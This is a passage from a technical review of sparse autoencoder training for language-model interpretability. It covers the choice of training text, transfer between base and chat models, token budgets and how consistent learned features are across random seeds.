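Other results seem to suggest that the text hardly matters. The same group had earlier trained SAEs on the base and chat versions of three models, always on the Pile and at a middle layer, and swapped them. These are the results on the chat models:

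| Chat model | SAE trained on | L0 | Variance explained | Rise in loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Chat version | 101 | 69.2% | 0.08 |
| | Base version | 126 | 60.9% | 0.10 |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat | Chat version | 27 | 76.1% | 0.43 |
| | Base version | 18 | 59.2% | 0.24 |
| Gemma 2B (first generation), chat | Chat version | 60 | 79.1% | 0.06 |
| | Base version | 219 | below zero | 6.99 |

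On Mistral-7B, the base SAE damaged the chat model's predictions only slightly more than the chat SAE did. On Qwen, the base SAE did less damage than the chat SAE, even though it explained less of the variance. Transfer failed completely on Gemma, whose weights differed unusually widely between the base and chat versions. Later work by others also found that transfer depends on the model and how its developers fine-tuned it.

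These figures leave out tokens with outlier norms, which made up less than 0.3% of activations and were mostly start-of-text markers and line breaks. SAEs trained on one model reconstructed the other model's outliers very badly. Including them cut the variance explained by the base SAE on Mistral's chat version from 61% to 32%. Fine-tuning the base SAE on 5 million tokens of chat-model activations fixed most of this. It then explained 65% of the variance with outliers included and raised the loss by 0.11. An SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens explained 69% and raised the loss by 0.08.

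The researchers also tested both Mistral SAEs on the chat model's replies to about 50 instructions. The chat SAE raised the loss by 0.30 and the base SAE by 0.33, so the model an SAE was trained on made little difference. Both SAEs did much worse on these replies than on the Pile.

### Feature drift

One explanation for the successful transfers is that fine-tuning barely changes the activations. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue that this is incomplete. They propose that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features are active and seldom creates new ones, so an SAE from the base model still has the right dictionary, but different latents fire.

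Galichin and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on SlimPajama for the base versions of six models: Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen2.5 3B and 7B. Each SAE had 65,536 latents, 100 of them active per token. Applying the SAEs to conversations instead of SlimPajama raised the unexplained variance by about 5 percentage points, and applying them to the chat model instead of the base model added another 2 to 3. For the Qwen2.5 SAEs, both increases were very small, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in the training data of Qwen's base models.

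To test their explanation, they ran the same SlimPajama text through both versions of each model and kept only the tokens whose two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which were 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on depth. Two measurements on these tokens support feature drift.

The first is the squared error of the SAE's reconstruction of the chat activation, divided by the squared distance between the chat and base activations. A value below 1 means that the reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is. The values ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so the base SAE captured much of what fine-tuning had changed.

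The second measure is the number of latents active in both versions divided by the number active in either. It ranged from 0.1 to 0.5, so if each version had 100 active latents, only about 18 to 67 would be shared. A useful control would be to compare two activations from the same model that are equally far apart, because SAE latents may change this much whenever an activation moves that far.

Refusal again shows the limits of a general SAE. On Gemma 2 2B, Galichin and colleagues chose the latents whose activity rose most on harmful prompts in the chat model. The best combination of 64 such latents had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the refusal direction, so it captured about a quarter of the direction's squared length. Latents chosen from the base model's activity reached 0.34, and the two sets shared only 5 of their 64 latents. The method allowed only positive coefficients, so it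 couldn't use latents that mark harmless prompts, which may explain some of the shortfall.

### How both findings can hold

The transfer experiments changed the model but kept the same text, and the main refusal comparison did the opposite. In studies that varied both, the text had the larger effect. Galichin and colleagues saw a loss of 5 points from changing the text and 2 to 3 from changing the model, and the base-model control in the refusal study gave the same ranking.

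The measures also differ in that variance explained and loss are averages over all tokens, while the refusal direction comes from one token per prompt. In a conversation of 500 tokens, that is 0.2% of the activations. An SAE could miss most of the direction at that token with almost no effect on the averages. A base-model SAE can therefore describe a chat model well overall and still lack a usable latent for refusal. Anyone reusing one should test it on the behaviour they want to study.

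### Adding a special domain

A researcher who has a general SAE and wants better coverage of mathematics or biology has three obvious options: train a new small SAE on domain text, fine-tune the general SAE on that text, or train a small second SAE on the general SAE's errors. The second SAE receives the activation x but learns to predict x − x̂, the part that the general SAE missed, and the two outputs are added.

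One study compared all three using gated SAEs on the residual stream at layer 12 of the first Gemma 2B. The domain texts were textbooks in subjects such as high-school physics and college mathematics, with 1 to 10 million tokens each. The general SAE had 16 latents per activation dimension, and the small SAEs had two.

Fine-tuning and direct training preserved the model's predictions on the textbooks slightly better. Fine-tuning improved the reconstruction but hardly changed the encoder, so the latents fired on the same examples as before and had the same interpretations.

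Compared with the directly trained SAE, the SAE trained on errors found latents that were rarer in ordinary web text and less like those in the general SAE. Two people scored 100 latents from each of these two SAEs for how specific they were to mathematics, without knowing which SAE a latent came from. The latents from the error-trained SAE, which included ones for the base case of a proof by induction and for factorised expressions, tended to score higher. The same was true for biology. This difference makes sense because the general SAE already represents common properties such as verbs, which a directly trained SAE has to learn again.

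Koriagin and colleagues tested the same idea on larger models and much more text. They added 1,024 latents for each domain, with about 5 active per token, and trained them on a billion tokens. On Russian, variance explained rose from 46% to 73% for their Qwen SAE but only from 66% to 71% for Llama Scope, which had less to gain. They also compared alternatives on transcripts of United Nations debates:

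| Method (Qwen2.5-7B) | General text: variance explained | L0 | UN debates: variance explained | L0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General SAE alone | 71.9% | 50 | 69.5% | 56 |
| Second SAE trained on errors | 71.9% | 50 | 77.4% | 61 |
| New latents added to the general SAE | 71.6% | 52 | 77.4% | 64 |
| Fine-tuning the whole SAE | 51.5% | 81 | 85.0% | 50 |

Fine-tuning fitted the debates best by far, but ruined the SAE for general text. In the textbook experiment, fine-tuning changed too little. The difference probably comes from the amount of training, which was at most 10 million tokens for the textbooks and a billion for the debates. At equal reconstruction, the second SAE needs only slightly fewer active latents here than adding new latents does, a difference of a few per token. Its practical benefit is that the original latents stay unchanged, so existing labels remain valid. Additions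 for several domains can also be combined. With the chemistry, Russian and UN additions all in place, the SAE still explained 71.5% of the variance on general text and 77.0% on the debates.

Koriagin and colleagues mostly measured reconstruction, which doesn't establish that the new latents represent domain concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test with known artificial features in which three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance. The blind ratings of the textbook latents are more direct evidence, though they come from two people and one model.

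### Training on conversations

Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a standard SAE for layer 19 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, built for a demonstration (retired by February 2026) in which users could adjust the latents during a chat. For this product, the company tried FineWeb, mixtures of web and chat text, and LMSYS-Chat-1M alone, and chose LMSYS-Chat-1M.

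The web-trained SAEs had interesting latents, but these carried over less well to chat. Goodfire guessed that many features that affect a reply are active on the chat format's special tokens, which web text lacks. That may be part of the reason, but the refusal study found that the choice of text had a large effect even with those tokens present.

Goodfire reported that mixtures of text sources gave a wider variety of latents, but also far more dead and very rare ones, and thought these latents worked less well for changing the model's behaviour. Goodfire suggests that with a fixed number of tokens, more diverse text contains fewer examples of each feature, so each latent gets less training. If so, a mixture needs more tokens than a single source. These are impressions reported without figures, so they are better treated as hypotheses to test on a short run than as findings.

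How conversations are fed to the model may also matter. The usual method, block training, joins documents end to end and cuts the result into pieces of, say, 2,048 tokens. A token near the start of one conversation can then attend to the end of an unrelated one, which changes its activation. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Block*, propose FAST, which runs each conversation through the model separately. The activations still go into a shuffled buffer before they reach the SAE.

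Li and colleagues compared FAST with block training on the Pile and block training on the same conversations, using 41 million tokens per SAE. GPT-4o then rated latents from 1 to 5 for how clear a pattern their five strongest examples showed. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the share rated 4 or 5 was:

| Training method | Latents rated 4 or 5 |
| --- | --- |
| Blocks from the Pile | 7.0% |
| Blocks from conversations | 10.2% |
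| Separate conversations (FAST) | 21.1% |

Changing the text added about 3 percentage points, and keeping conversations separate added 11. Longer contexts don't explain the improvement. FAST allowed up to 8,192 tokens per conversation, but when Li and colleagues limited it to 2,048 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its squared error was still about 35% lower than that of block training on conversations, and 83% lower on special tokens. In another test, they put 512 unrelated tokens before each conversation, and the gradients in early training became noisier, as they expected.

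The benefit may be smaller in a full training run. These SAEs were trained on roughly a tenth as many tokens as most of those discussed here, and even with FAST, nearly four in five latents were rated 3 or lower. The reconstruction tests used separate conversations, as FAST's training does. Some of the benefit may also come from outliers. The first token of a text often has a massive activation, and separate conversations produce many more first tokens than blocks do. Unless a filter removes these tokens, the SAE trains on more examples of the tokens that block-trained SAEs reconstruct worst.

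Still, processing each conversation separately is easy to implement and matches how people use a chat model. Masking attention between conversations in the same block should have much the same effect and waste less computation on short texts, though Li and colleagues don't report testing this.

### Do chat-trained SAEs help on real tasks?

In a 2025 report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether training SAEs on better text makes them useful for detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They compared the SAEs with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled activations. They used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, with about 4,000 training prompts and a separate set of 3,850 whose sources and disguises differed from those in training.

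The linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, where AUROC is the probability that the probe rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A classifier using a single SAE latent did much worse. Classifiers using several latents could match the probe on familiar prompts but were worse on unfamiliar ones. The team had hoped for the opposite, expecting a few meaningful latents to be less easily misled by accidental patterns in the training prompts.

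The team suspected that the training text was part of the reason the SAEs did worse than a linear probe. The original Gemma Scope SAEs for chat models were trained on the chat model's activations, but on pretraining text formatted as user prompts. The team trained new SAEs on conversations and also fine-tuned the old ones on them. Each approach closed only about half the gap to the probe. Resetting some latents before fine-tuning, or adding the task's own prompts to the training text, made no clear difference.

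Some of the information was missing from the reconstructions. A linear probe trained on the original SAEs' reconstructions scored 0.048 lower on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the real activations. Fine-tuning the SAEs on conversations only narrowed this gap to 0.039. Harmful intent may also be too loose a concept for a few latents to express, in which case no choice of text would fix the problem.

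For those who still want a chat SAE, Smith and colleagues recommend taking an SAE trained on pretraining text and fine-tuning it on some chat data, because this takes the least compute and did as well as the other methods. McDougall and colleagues did this for Gemma Scope 2, using conversations with prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and OpenAssistant, an open collection of assistant dialogues, and replies from the Gemma models. Google DeepMind (2025) presents the resulting tools as a way to analyse chatbot behaviour.

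The SAEs did help the team check its data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed such differences before the main comparison, which also helped the linear probe. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results without SAEs, using simple methods to find accidental patterns and spot poor data.

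Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, tested whether a latent can represent a more abstract property across different kinds of text. They searched for latents that show whether a question can be answered from the information given, using the Gemma Scope SAEs for chat-tuned Gemma 2 and 2,000 questions about short passages. The best latents were right about 80% of the time on similar questions, compared with about 90% for linear probes.

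Both methods gave uneven results on other data. At layer 31, some of the chosen latents did well on equations with unknown variables, and a few matched the probe on another set of passage questions. They did badly on yes/no questions. The probe did badly on questions about celebrities' ages, where a few latents did better. Combining more latents improved accuracy on familiar questions but not on the others.

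At layer 20, the researchers found that good latents existed for the yes/no, equation and celebrity questions, but the search on passage questions had picked different ones. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that an SAE lacks a feature, and the examples used for the search need as much variety as the training text. The study can't show whether training on conversations would have helped, because these SAEs came from the original release, which used formatted pretraining text.

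### Which text to use

For most chat models, the best starting point is a general SAE fine-tuned on conversations. Other purposes call for different text:

| Purpose | Training text | Main caution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploring a base model | A random sample of its pretraining data, or a broad public mix | Check languages and subjects that the mix may lack |
| Exploring a chat model | Broad text first, then conversations in the model's own chat format, kept separate | Good average scores may hide missing behaviours |
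| Studying one chat behaviour, such as refusal | Conversations with many examples of the behaviour and many without it | Very narrow text may split one feature over many latents |
| Comparing a base model with its chat version | The same text for both models, including conversations | Remove outlier tokens and test transfer first |
| Adding a subject or language to an existing SAE | Domain text, used to train a second SAE on the first one's errors | Inspect the new latents as well as the reconstruction |
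| Getting the best reconstruction in one domain only | Domain text, used to fine-tune the whole SAE | The result may no longer work on general text |
| Detecting a property for which labels exist | Labelled examples for a linear probe, with an SAE at most as a check on the data | Test on text from other sources |

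## Deciding how many tokens to train on

The right number of tokens depends on what the SAE is for. If it only has to reconstruct activations well, a few tens of millions of tokens may be enough. If its individual latents must reappear in a second training run, it needs far more, and some latents won't reappear however long training lasts. Published budgets differ too much to settle the question. The FAST experiments used 41 million tokens per SAE, while Gao and colleagues used 40 billion for their largest SAE on GPT-4.

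Recurrence across training runs matters whenever a conclusion depends on a particular latent. If a latent for legal citations appears in one run but not in the next, its presence or absence is weak evidence about the language model.

### Matching the latents of two SAEs

Latents have no fixed order, so latent 12 in one SAE has no relation to latent 12 in another. Comparing two SAEs therefore requires pairing up their latents first. The usual measure of likeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.

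Suppose two SAEs, A and B, have three latents each, and their decoder directions have these similarities:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

A2 and A3 are both closest to B1, but only one can be paired with it. The best pairing is A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, for a total of 2.05. Pairing A3 with B1 instead would lower the total to 1.90.

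In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) also match the encoder rows separately. They count a latent as shared if both matchings pair it with the same counterpart and both similarities are at least 0.7. Suppose the encoder rows in the example give the same three pairs, with similarities of 0.85, 0.60 and 0.25. Only A1 passes, so the shared-feature ratio (the share of latents with a close one-to-one match) is 1/3.

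A looser measure compares each latent with its nearest neighbour among the other SAE's decoder directions, and by that measure all three latents in A would have a match. In real SAEs, one-to-one pairing and nearest neighbours usually give similar results. Requiring the encoder rows to agree can make more difference, so it is worth checking which measure a paper uses.

The cut-off of 0.7 is a convention, but latents with higher similarity do tend to have more similar meanings. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) had a language model explain matched latents from two runs and rate how alike the explanations were, from 1 to 10. Pairs with a similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, while those between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1.

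### Different seeds, different latents

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same model and the same text in the same order, changing only the random seed for the starting weights. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on an MLP in Pythia-160M for 8 billion tokens, shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Residual-stream SAEs shared fewer latents than MLP ones on two other small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM, but not on Pythia.

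Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the latent paired with it in another SAE responded to fragments of longer words. A single run therefore misses some interpretable latents.

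The ratio rose with training time and fell when the SAE had more latents or more of them were active per token. So a wider dictionary makes it harder to learn the same latents in two training runs, and it also takes more compute per token.

Overlap also depends on the type of SAE. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap in standard and gated SAEs trained with an L1 penalty than in TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. Song and colleagues found the reverse for standard SAEs. After 500 million tokens on Pythia-160M, their TopK SAEs had an average matched similarity of 0.80, gated SAEs came close, and standard SAEs scored lower. An average similarity of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80% of latents are shared. Their standard SAEs had many latents that rarely fired, which pulled the average down, so the results may differ partly because of how well each group trained its standard SAEs. Gated SAEs did reasonably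 well in both studies.

### Unstable latents and shared subspaces

A latent that doesn't recur across runs may still describe something real. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues argue in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) that different runs often use different directions to describe the same region of activation space. Any two non-parallel vectors in a plane can describe every point in it, so two SAEs could represent the plane equally well without sharing any latents.

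One study trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and each on a billion tokens of FineWeb. It counted how often each latent reappeared in the other runs, matching latents by nearest neighbour with a cut-off of 0.7. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs. About 10% were unstable and reappeared in at most 5%.

The unstable latents fired less than half as often as the stable ones, and removing four times as many of them still did much less harm to reconstruction and next-token prediction. Their explanations tended to concern spelling, such as words starting with "Tro", whereas stable latents more often represented phrases or grammatical roles.

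The evidence for shared subspaces is that the main dimensions of the unstable latents' decoder directions in one run accounted for the unstable directions in another run almost as well as for those in the same run. This supports the argument, but the unstable directions effectively spanned 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions. A random subspace of that size would capture about the same percentage of any vector's squared length on average, so some of the overlap is expected by chance.

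Gerasimov and colleagues showed more clearly that the mechanism can work by training SAEs on artificial activations, which they built from 80 ordinary features and 20 that all lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the ordinary features in nearly every run, but latents for the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. How many unstable latents in real models arise this way is unknown.

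More tokens help only up to a point. When Gerasimov and colleagues varied the budget from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off near 8%. The stable share was still rising at the end, but more and more slowly. Switching from TopK to a standard SAE had a larger effect. At an L0 of 62, the standard SAE had an unstable share of 0.3% and a stable share of 81%, but it explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK at an L0 of 64.

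Measuring stability can also catch problems that automated interpretability scores miss. SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights could still get high scores, even though very few of their latents recurred across seeds.

### Budgets from 5 million to 500 million tokens

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues directly tested how much data an SAE needs. They trained standard, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs on one layer each of Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B. They used FineWeb text and budgets of 5, 25, 50 and 500 million activations.

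Reconstruction approached its final level early in training. A BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 latents and an L0 of about 80, recovered 97.9% of the loss at 5 million activations, 98.5% at 25 million and 98.7% at 500 million. The unrecovered loss was about 60% larger at 5 million than at 500 million, but only about 15% larger at 25 million.

Most other SAEBench scores did not change consistently with the token budget. Automated interpretability on Gemma was slightly better at 500 million tokens than at 5 million, but not reliably different from 50 million. In standard SAEs, feature absorption got worse with more data.

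The latents themselves took much longer to settle. Ghosh and colleagues matched each smaller-budget SAE to the 500-million one, using Paulo and Belrose's strict criterion:

| Model | SAE type | Shared at 5 million | At 25 million | At 50 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | Standard | 28% | 41% | 47% |
| | BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | Standard | 19% | 25% | 30% |
| | BatchTopK | 1% | 9% | 18% |
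| Pythia-160M | Standard | 24% | 29% | 32% |
| | BatchTopK | 2% | 8% | 15% |

After 5 million tokens, the BatchTopK SAE on Gemma already reconstructed fairly well but shared almost no latents with the reference. Rare features are probably part of the reason. A feature that occurs ten times per million tokens appears 50 times in 5 million tokens and 5,000 times in 500 million. This fits Song and colleagues' results for TopK SAEs on Pythia, where the rarest latents had an average similarity of 0.51 between runs and the most frequent had 0.96.

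The table doesn't show how high the percentage could go, because the study didn't compare two SAEs trained on 500 million tokens with different seeds. The 29% could be close to the maximum or far below it. The GPT-2 study also covered Gemma-2-2B, where 56% of TopK latents at layer 12 were stable after a billion tokens. That suggests room for improvement, although the criterion was looser.

The runs also seem to have started from the same weights. Of three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print as examples, two have the same index in both SAEs (2782 and 1507). With independent starting weights and at least 16,384 latents, such matches would be very unlikely. If the starting weights were shared, the ratios are probably higher than independent seeds would give. Latents that died early could even count as shared without having learned anything, because they roughly keep their starting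 weights.

### Fresh data or training steps?

A smaller budget can mean fewer training steps or the same number of steps on less data. Ghosh and colleagues write that they fixed the number of steps and varied only the data, but also that they used each activation once. These can't both be true at their batch size of 2,048. A single pass takes about 244,000 steps for 500 million activations and about 2,400 for 5 million. Keeping the steps fixed would mean using each of the 5 million activations about 100 times.

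Judging by their sparsity, the small runs probably took many more than 2,400 steps. Following SAEBench, the training code raised the sparsity penalty gradually over the first 5,000 steps, so a run of 2,400 steps would have ended with the penalty at about half its full value. Halving the penalty in these standard SAEs roughly triples L0, from 84 to 271 in one case. But the standard SAE trained on 5 million activations had an L0 of 83, almost the same as the reference. The other possibility is that the researchers shortened the warm-up for the small runs.

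If every run took the same number of training steps, the result shows that fresh data matters even when the amount of training doesn't change. But if each run made a single pass over its data, poor matching at 5 million tokens might just mean that the SAE had barely been trained. The sparsity figures fit the first reading better, though in that case the small runs saved no compute on SAE updates.

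Training on a subsample of the activations didn't reduce the language model's compute. The code kept 1%, 5% or 10% of the activations each time it refilled the buffer, so the model still had to process the full stream of text. Five million activations sampled from 500 million tokens come from about 490,000 passages of 1,024 tokens, at roughly ten per passage. A run that stopped after 5 million tokens would cover fewer than 5,000 passages, with much less variety. The good reconstruction at 5 million is therefore an optimistic guide to what a short run would achieve.

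### Random or diverse activations

Ghosh and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing which activations to keep. Random sampling gives every activation the same chance, so common kinds remain common in the sample. Farthest-point sampling starts with one activation and repeatedly adds the one farthest from all those already chosen.

Long vectors tend to be far from everything else, so farthest-point sampling tends to select activations with high norms. The 5 million activations it selected had an average norm 29% higher than the full stream's in Gemma-2-2B and 34% higher in Qwen3-8B. Random samples had almost exactly the same average norm as the full stream. The researchers had already removed start-of-text tokens and activations with more than ten times the reference norm. Without that filter, farthest-point sampling would probably have selected massive activations.

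Random sampling gave better reconstruction, as expected when the test text has the ordinary mix of activations. At 5 million, the BatchTopK SAE described above recovered 97.9% of the loss with random sampling and 95.1% with farthest-point sampling. But farthest-point sampling scored higher on automated interpretability in 79% of the matched comparisons across models, designs and budgets.

Part of that advantage may come from sparsity. SAEs trained on farthest-point samples usually had fewer active latents on ordinary text, probably because they had adapted to larger activations. Fewer active latents generally go with higher interpretability scores. These are the scores for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with 16,384 latents, trained on 50 million activations:

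| Sampling | L0 | Automated interpretability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 80 | 0.835 |
| Farthest-point | 116 | 0.811 |
| Random | 160 | 0.778 |

The farthest-point SAE had a target L0 of 160 but ended up at 116, and its score is about what would be expected of a randomly sampled SAE at that L0. The same is true of JumpReLU in this setting. Matryoshka SAEs gained more than expected from their sparsity, so diversity may help some designs. Random sampling is still the better default, particularly since farthest-point sampling adds distance calculations without reducing the amount of text the language model has to process.

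### When the dictionaries should agree

Ghosh and colleagues prove that an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data and one trained on all of it will converge to the same encoder rows and decoder directions, apart from their order, as the amount of data grows. The theorem needs four conditions:

- Both runs have the same design and loss, and their data represent the same overall distribution.
- With enough data, the average loss on each sample comes close to the true average for every possible setting of the SAE's weights.
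- Training finds weights that are close to the best possible for its sample.
- All the best solutions contain the same latents, and any clearly different set of latents has a clearly higher loss.

Random sampling meets the first condition, but farthest-point sampling doesn't. The second condition is a standard assumption and is reasonable for a large random sample, but the other two are doubtful.

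Training an SAE is a non-convex problem, so it can end at many different local optima. Paulo and Belrose attribute their results to this. If two seeds give different latents on identical data, at least one of the last two conditions must be failing in practice. Features that share a plane would violate the fourth condition, because several sets of latents would be equally good. Latents in most SAEs can't be negative, so a property with two opposite directions needs two latents. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that such pairs are a known obstacle to recovering a unique dictionary.

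Even if all four conditions held, the theorem wouldn't say how many tokens are enough.

Disagreement between runs does not prove that the latents are wrong. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on artificial data with 80 true features. The average similarity was 0.95 to the true features but only 0.77 between runs, because the spare latents gave each run several acceptable ways to represent a feature.

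### A pilot with two seeds and two budgets

No published budget carries over reliably to another model, layer and width, but a small pilot can show whether more tokens would help.

1. Choose an early, a middle and a late layer, since stability varies with depth. In GPT-2, 22% of TopK latents were unstable at layer 4 and 3% at layer 10. Use the final width, sparsity and mix of text, with duplicates removed.
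2. Pick two budgets about a factor of four apart, such as 50 million and 200 million tokens. At each budget, train two SAEs with different starting weights on the same activations in the same order, using each activation once.
3. Scale the schedule to the length of the run. Karvonen and colleagues spend 2% of a 500-million-token run raising the sparsity penalty and the last 20% lowering the learning rate. A checkpoint from the middle of a long run is not a fair substitute for a finished short one.
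4. On held-out text, measure L0 and the rise in loss for all four SAEs. Then compute the shared-feature ratio between the two seeds at each budget, leaving out dead latents and reporting rare and common latents separately.

At each layer, the four SAEs need as many updates in total as one SAE trained on 500 million tokens. They can share activations, so the language model has to process only 200 million tokens.

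Suppose the increase in loss drops from 0.21 to 0.20 between the two budgets, while the shared-feature ratio rises from 18% to 37%. If the SAE only has to reconstruct activations, 50 million tokens are enough, because the 0.01 difference is about as large as the noise between runs on Gemma-7B. If people will label and study individual latents, a third budget of 800 million is worth trying. Measuring the results at 800 million is safer than extrapolating, because the gains shrink as training continues.

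Suppose instead that the ratio only goes from 37% to 39%. More tokens would then help little, and changing the SAE is a better use of compute. A narrower dictionary, fewer active latents or an L1-trained design may each raise the ratio, but with somewhat worse reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues avoided most of that loss by pooling latents from several runs, removing near-duplicates and building a new SAE from the latents that recurred most often. After about 2 million tokens of further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, replace the encoder with a separate optimisation for each activation. They report dictionaries 17.6% more consistent across seeds than the average of six SAE designs, but the extra optimisation makes the method harder to apply to every layer.

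If the pilot SAE has to be narrower than the final one, the final SAE's token budget should be scaled up with its width. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for the loss to converge grew roughly as the number of latents to the power 0.6 in GPT-2 and 0.65 in GPT-4. An SAE with four times as many latents would therefore need about 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens. This rule is about reconstruction loss, and learning reproducible latents may require a larger increase.

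TPP is as poor a guide as SCR for deciding when to stop training. In the training runs that *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* describes, TPP scores improved over time when the test removed up to 20 latents but declined when it removed 50 or more.

The pilot is enough to set a token budget for the dictionary as a whole, but not to establish that any one latent in the final SAE is reliable. If a finding depends on a particular latent, it is worth training a second SAE on that layer with a different seed and the full budget to check that the latent reappears.

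## Training on text the model wrote itself

A language model can also generate the training text for its own SAE. Researchers sample documents from the model, run them back through it, and train the SAE on the resulting activations, with no outside data. *FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) tested this on seven models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. The resulting SAEs did about as well as ones trained on web text.

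### The case for it

The developers of many open models, including Llama, don't disclose their pretraining data, so outsiders can't sample from it. They usually substitute collections such as FineWeb, which may contain subjects or formats the model never learned. Cho and colleagues suspect that an SAE trained on such text learns latents that describe the text more than the model. The model's own samples should avoid this, because every token is sampled from the model's own predicted probabilities. Self-generated text might also help with models for biology or robotics, where outside data is expensive.

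A model still produces activations on unfamiliar text, and a latent that describes those activations describes something the model computes, so the worry about such text is only partly right. Whether that latent is useful depends on the text the model will process in use. Training on the model's own samples also can't prevent latents that merely track one token. Bricken and colleagues found such latents even after shuffling a model's weights.

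Model-written text often comes from a different model than the one under study. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains users' prompts and replies from many chat models, so for any one of those models, most of the replies come from others. The instruction dataset Alpaca consists largely of text from an OpenAI model. The argument about matching a model's distribution applies fully only to text that the same model sampled without a prompt. If a person wrote the prompt, the argument applies only to the reply.

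### How FaithfulSAE worked

Cho and colleagues generated about 100 million to 180 million tokens from each model by giving it only the token that marks the start of a text and letting it continue. They trained TopK SAEs on one layer per model, usually three quarters of the way through, using 100 million tokens (150 million for Llama 3.1 8B). The SAEs had 12,288 to 18,432 latents, with 48 to 80 active per token. This is narrow for the larger models. On Llama 3.1 8B, the SAEs had only four times as many latents as the activations had dimensions, half as many as the narrowest Llama Scope SAEs.

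For comparison, they trained SAEs with the same settings on the Pile and FineWeb. They also trained SAEs for Pythia 1.4B and 2.8B on three instruction datasets (FLAN, Open-Instruct and Alpaca). The Pythia models are base models trained only on the Pile, so instructions paired with answers should be relatively unfamiliar to them.

### Agreement between seeds

Each setting had two SAEs with different random seeds. Cho and colleagues computed the shared-feature ratio from decoder directions alone, so it isn't directly comparable with the stricter ratios of Paulo and Belrose. These are the results for the Pythia models:

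| Training text | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 1.4B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's own samples | 0.2911 | 0.7145 |
| The other Pythia model's samples | 0.2288 | 0.6887 |
| Alpaca | 0.2231 | 0.7138 |
| Open-Instruct | 0.2210 | 0.7134 |
| FLAN | 0.1283 | 0.6113 |

On Pythia 2.8B, the model's own samples gave clearly higher agreement than any instruction dataset. On Pythia 1.4B, only FLAN gave much lower agreement than the model's own samples. The gap between those samples and Alpaca was about 10 latents out of 14,336, which isn't evidence of a real difference because each ratio comes from a single pair of SAEs.

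Against web text, the model's own samples mostly did worse:

| Model | Own samples | Pile | FineWeb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 0.5258 | 0.5405 | 0.5209 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.5517 | 0.5778 | 0.5789 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.3881 | 0.3889 | 0.4229 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.1835 | 0.2222 | 0.2248 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0914 | 0.1066 | 0.0936 |

(The paper's prose gives the ratio as lower than both web datasets for every model, but its table has GPT-2 slightly above FineWeb.)

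Cho and colleagues had expected the models' own samples to work better than web text. They suggest that web text is diverse enough to cover what these models learned, and that Llama and Gemma had already been trained on similar text. That would explain equal results, but not why the models' own samples did worse. Some other property of the text, probably its variety, must matter too.

The text made much less difference than the model did, with ratios ranging from 0.09 to 0.71 across models. The learning rate, which was lower for the larger models, may explain part of this variation. The three models with a rate of 0.0001 or less all had ratios below 0.3, while the others were all above 0.38. Latents that have moved little from their random starting weights won't match between seeds, so the SAEs on larger models may have needed more training.

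The most useful comparison would be between SAEs trained on Pythia's own samples and SAEs trained on its pretraining data, the Pile, which is public. Cho and colleagues trained Pythia SAEs on the Pile and used them in the tests below, but didn't report their shared-feature ratios.

### Probing and reconstruction

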